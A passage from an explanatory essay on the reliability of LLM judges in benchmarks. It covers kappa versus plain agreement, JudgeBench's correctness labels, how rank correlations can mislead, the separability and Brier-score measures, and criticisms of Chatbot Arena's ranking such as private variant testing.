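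A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Repeatability also depends on temperature, which Norman and colleagues set to 0 for every judge. At that setting, a model writes its most probable output each time, so its verdicts can vary little.

### Agreement on single comparisons

AlpacaFarm's simulated raters agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of pairs. Dubois and colleagues found that a further person agreed with that majority on 66%, and the best single prompt for GPT-4 reached 68%. The simulated raters were therefore about as good as another person, as were the larger judges in HREF, but random guessing would have reached 50%.

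Cohen's kappa takes account of chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept the same mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. If people prefer the first answer in half of the pairs and the second in the rest, chance agreement is 0.50. A judge that agrees with them 85% of the time then has a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

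Norman and colleagues report much lower values. On MT-Bench, their 21 judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of pairs, but kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51, and a judge with 85% agreement typically had a kappa of about 0.48. They conclude that plain agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell answers apart. They attribute the gap to MT-Bench's three possible labels (first, second and tie), which would produce agreement on a third of pairs by chance. This explains only a small part of the gap, because 85% agreement with a chance level of one third would give a kappa of 0.78.

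Ties explain the difference better. Norman and colleagues leave out the pairs that people called ties when they calculate the 85%, but apparently not when they calculate kappa. Suppose people prefer the first answer in 400 pairs, the second in 400, and call 200 ties. A judge never calls a tie, chooses each position half the time, and matches people on 85% of the 800 clear pairs, which is 680 pairs. Over all 1,000 pairs, the observed agreement is 0.68. The chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40, so

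κ = (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.47

Without the ties, the same judge would have a kappa of 0.70. In this example, the correction for chance lowers the figure by 15 points and the ties lower it by another 23.

Two other results support this explanation. Counting ties lowered GPT-4's agreement with Zheng and colleagues' experts from 85% to 66%, which gives a kappa of 0.49 if chance agreement is one third. On RewardBench, which has no ties, Claude Opus 4.6 had 94.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.88, almost exactly what the formula gives for two balanced labels.

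A kappa of 0.48 is also similar to the agreement between human experts. In Zheng and colleagues' study, experts agreed with one another 63% of the time when ties were included, which gives a kappa of about 0.45.

Leaving out ties when checking a judge has a cost, because ties are close pairs, where length bias has the most influence.

### Preferences and correct answers

MT-Bench's labels record which answers people preferred, and people may prefer a wrong answer. *JudgeBench* labels answers by correctness instead. The researchers had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times each, on subjects from law and physics to programming. They kept the questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and paired correct answers with incorrect ones to make 350 pairs. Because the same model wrote both answers in a pair, their style gives a judge little help in identifying the correct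 one.

In the original tests, a judge saw each pair in both orders and got credit for it only if it chose the correct answer at least once and never chose the wrong one. GPT-4o scored 51% with a simple prompt and 57% with Arena-Hard's, and o3-mini scored 81% at its highest reasoning setting. *JudgeBench* describes GPT-4o's results as close to random guessing. This is too harsh, because a judge that guessed at random each time would choose the correct answer in both orders for only 25% of pairs. It would reach 50% only if it always picked the same answer in both orders.

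The test was also unusually hard for GPT-4o, because the pairs came from questions it could not answer consistently. When the researchers built new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's score as a judge fell from 64% to 45%. Models generally judged the answers about as well as they solved the questions themselves, but they were better at judging than solving in mathematics and worse in programming.

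Newer judges do much better. In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair once, and GPT-4o chose the correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 96% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares some of their judges on the two kinds of label.

| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench | Rank of 21 | Kappa on JudgeBench | Rank of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 1 | 0.841 | 2 |
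| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 2 | 0.875 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 | 3 | 0.545 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 5 | 0.283 | 20 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 | 17 | 0.715 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.396 | 19 | 0.325 | 17 |

Llama 3.3 70B matches human preferences about as well as the best judges do, but it is one of the worst at recognizing a correct answer. It also had the strongest preference for longer answers in Soumik's expansion pairs. The ranks on MT-Bench mean little by themselves, because neighboring judges differ by less than 0.01 on average. The differences on JudgeBench are much larger.

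A high score on JudgeBench does not make a judge suitable for every benchmark. If two answers to the apple question are both correct, the judge has to decide which one is more useful, and JudgeBench does not test that.

### From single verdicts to a ranking

A judge can be wrong about many single pairs and still rank models correctly, because random mistakes cancel out. Suppose people prefer model A's answer on 60% of instructions and model B's on 40%, and a judge makes random mistakes on 35% of instructions. A's win rate is then

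0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 53%

A's lead is smaller than it should be, but over AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, the judge would still put A first about 96% of the time.

Mistakes that consistently favor one model do not cancel out, so a judge can agree with people on most instructions and still rank the models wrongly. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 52% of instructions, and a judge agrees with them on 95% of instructions. If the judge wrongly picks B on the other 5% because B's answers are longer, A's win rate falls to 47% and B ranks first.

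*From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) reports that judges' accuracy on mathematics was often about 80%, yet they consistently ranked models by how well the models solved the problems. The paper still advises against relying on individual verdicts, especially in law or health care.

Han and Kim measured all three kinds of reliability on the same Arena contests. To measure repeatability, they had each judge evaluate 500 contests three times.

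| Judge | Same verdict all three times (%) | Kappa with single votes | Kendall correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 81 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

GPT-6 Luna usually repeated its verdicts but hardly agreed with voters. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the models in almost the same order as voters did, but its kappa of 0.30 means it matched only about 60% of individual votes. Han and Kim had removed the human ties, so every tie a judge called counted as a disagreement. When Flash-Lite picked a winner, it matched about 70% of votes.

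Flash-Lite's verdicts were also steadier than the human votes. For 22 of the 23 pairs of models with a clear human preference, 25 verdicts were enough to identify the voters' preferred model at least 95% of the time. Eight of the pairs needed 50 or more human votes to reach the same rate.

With only nine models, the ranking alone could not show whether a judge was biased or just inaccurate. Han and Kim simulated judges that made as many mistakes as the real ones, but at random. Every real judge's correlation was within the range these simulations produced.

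### How a wide range of models raises the correlation

Length-controlled AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking was 0.98 for 38 models, but about 0.91 when Li and colleagues looked only at 20 leading ones. The first correlation was higher because the comparison included more weak models, which almost any judge can tell from strong ones.

Suppose people rank nine models from A to I. A judge recognizes which models are strong, middling and weak, but reverses the order within each group:

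| Group | People's order | Judge's order |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | A, B, C | C, B, A |
| Middling | D, E, F | F, E, D |
| Weak | G, H, I | I, H, G |

In each group, two models are two places off and one is in the right place, so the squared differences sum to 3 × 8 = 24. The Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 24) / (9 × 80) = 0.80. The judge orders 27 of the 36 pairs correctly, so the Kendall correlation is (27 − 9) / 36 = 0.50. Yet the judge is wrong about every pair of similar models. For A, B and C alone, both correlations are −1.

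AlpacaFarm's results show a milder form of this effect. Across eleven models, the simulated and human rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.94 among only the models that Dubois and colleagues had trained themselves, which excluded both the strongest and the weakest of the eleven.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) makes the same point about search engines. Adding more systems of varying quality can raise the correlation even if the judge cannot separate the best ones. But a developer usually wants to compare a few strong systems, or two versions of the same one. Single verdicts are also less reliable when the models are close in quality. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time for models of similar quality and nearly 100% of the time for those far apart.

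This helps to explain why Don-Yehiya and colleagues found an average Kendall correlation of only 0.48 for 22 more closely matched models. At that correlation, the judge and Arena's voters disagree on the order of about 60 of the 231 pairs of models. Part of the difference from 0.98 is due to the choice of measure, because Kendall correlations are usually lower than Spearman correlations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a Kendall correlation of 0.48 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.67.

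The low correlation probably comes mainly from consistent differences between the judge and the voters. Comparing every pair of models, instead of comparing each with a single baseline, hardly raised it. With every pair compared, it also hardly changed between 50 and 750 prompts, although more prompts reduce random error. The judge and the voters may value different things, and they also saw different questions. Arena's ranking covers whatever its visitors ask, while two thirds of the prompts in Arena-Hard 2.0 are hard technical ones.

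### Counting only the differences a benchmark can detect

A rank correlation treats a lead of 0.1 points like a lead of 20. Li and colleagues therefore proposed two other measures. Separability is the share of pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Agreement with confidence intervals uses only the pairs that Arena's votes can separate, and gives the benchmark a score for each:

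- +1 if it separates the two models and puts them in Arena's order
- −1 if it separates them and puts them in the opposite order
- 0 if it cannot separate them

The final figure is the average. If Arena separates ten pairs and a benchmark gets eight right, one wrong and leaves one undecided, its agreement is (8 − 1) / 10 = 70%. These are the results for the 20 leading models:

| Benchmark | Spearman correlation | Agreement with confidence intervals (%) | Separability (%) |
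|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.913 | 26.1 | 22.6 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.908 | 81.2 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.941 | 89.1 | 87.4 |

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval have almost the same correlation but very different agreement. Arena separated 163 of the 190 pairs (85.8%), while MT-Bench separated only 43. Even if all 43 were ranked correctly, MT-Bench's agreement could be no higher than 43 / 163 = 26%, which is its actual score. MT-Bench therefore put few or none of the pairs it separated in the wrong order, but it left most pairs undecided.

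A benchmark can also separate models with high statistical confidence but put them in the wrong order. When Li and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's GPT-4 Turbo judge with Claude 3 Opus, separability fell only from 87.4% to 83.7%, but agreement fell from 89.1% to 66.7% and the Spearman correlation from 0.94 to 0.77. Claude 3 Opus gave fewer harsh verdicts and sometimes treated small errors in code or mathematics as minor, even when they ruined the final answer.

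To penalize unjustified confidence, Li and colleagues also treated each benchmark as a forecast. They used its scores and their uncertainty to calculate the probability that one model ranks above another in Arena. The Brier score is the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the first model does rank higher and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.9 costs 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, while a forecast of 0.5 always costs 0.25. Lower scores are better.

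Arena-Hard scored 0.07, MT-Bench 0.09 and AlpacaEval 0.11. MT-Bench did better than AlpacaEval because it made less confident predictions, so its errors were penalized less. A random sample of 20,000 Arena votes scored 0.08, so Arena-Hard predicted Arena's full ranking about as well as that sample did. Arena-Hard used a similar number of judgments, with 1,000 for each model. This is strong evidence that the first Arena-Hard could stand in for Arena's voters when comparing the leading models of early 2024. The low correlations for newer models show that such evidence does not necessarily apply to other models, prompts and judges.

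### What voters can judge

All of these comparisons treat the human ranking as correct. Visitors to Arena can judge whether an answer addresses their question, is easy to follow and has a tone they like. They may be much worse at checking facts, since people often ask about things they do not know. Someone who asks how to stop a cut apple from browning can see which answer is clearer, but testing whether salt water works would take an hour, and most people will vote before then.

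*JudgeBench* argues that this problem gets worse as questions get harder. A rater with little time may choose the answer that sounds more plausible or is simply longer.

In one AlpacaFarm comparison, the simulated raters were probably closer to the truth than the human raters. The human raters gave a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback a win rate of 55.1% against the baseline, and gave ChatGPT 52.9%. The simulated raters gave ChatGPT 61.4%, and gave a version of the small model trained on simulated feedback 46.8%. Dubois and colleagues did not expect such a small model to be much better than ChatGPT. They suspect that ChatGPT lost among the human raters because they had asked it to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and the raters liked longer ones. This disagreement lowered the measured correlation between the simulated and human raters.

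People also change their minds. When an expert disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the expert GPT-4's judgment. The experts considered it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their verdict in 34%. Some may have noticed a real mistake, while others may have been swayed by a confident explanation.

Single votes on Arena are especially hard to interpret. Han and Kim report that Arena had twelve models judge 1,460 contests in a 2026 analysis. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. In Han and Kim's own data, three judges from different providers all contradicted the voter in 15.8% of the contests where all three picked a winner. If the judges had disagreed with the voter independently of one another, this would have happened in only 3.5%.

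Either the judges share a bias, or some voters chose an answer that most readers would consider worse. Each contest has only one vote, so these figures cannot show which is true. Han and Kim found that all three judges reached the same wrong conclusion on only one of the 23 pairs of models with a clear human preference. This suggests that many of the disagreements came from unusual votes, which cancel out when votes are combined into a ranking. A bias shared by most voters would not cancel out, and more votes would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

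### Criticism of Arena's ranking

The way models enter the ranking could distort it even if every vote were sound. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported in 2025 that Arena let a small group of developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. It named Meta, Google and Amazon as the main beneficiaries. In its simulations, choosing the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. The researchers also submitted private versions to the real site and found that a developer could gain an advantage even by submitting identical models.

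Identical models can differ in score only by chance, and with enough votes the differences are small. If ten scores follow a normal distribution, the highest is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With 3,000 votes per version in evenly matched contests, chance produces a standard deviation of about 6 Elo points, so the best of ten identical models would gain about 10 points. Chance alone would produce an average gain of 100 points only if each version had as few as about 30 votes. With 3,000 votes, most of a 100-point gain would therefore have to come from real differences in how much voters like the versions.

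Such a gain can still mislead, because a developer with ten attempts can find the length, tone and layout that voters like best, which a competitor with one attempt cannot do.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that Arena showed proprietary models to voters more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. The developers of proprietary models therefore received more data about what Arena's visitors ask and prefer. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may become too specialized in the formats and subjects popular on the site.

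*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find answers to typical questions, not how well a model handles long tasks with serious consequences. The point about long tasks is convincing for a ranking of chat answers. But the paper draws mainly on the findings about private testing and unequal sampling, which concern how models compete for votes and do not show that voters reward persuasion over substance. The effects of length and formatting on votes are more relevant evidence, although longer answers may also be more useful.

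Arena's style control, Expert category and newer agent leaderboards address parts of this criticism. But outsiders still cannot fully check how private testing affects the results, because Arena releases only a fraction of its votes.

These problems also affect the benchmarks that researchers validate against Arena. If private testing has raised a model's rank, an accurate judge will disagree with Arena and appear to be wrong. A judge will also appear accurate if it favors the same length and layout as the voters, because its results will agree with theirs.
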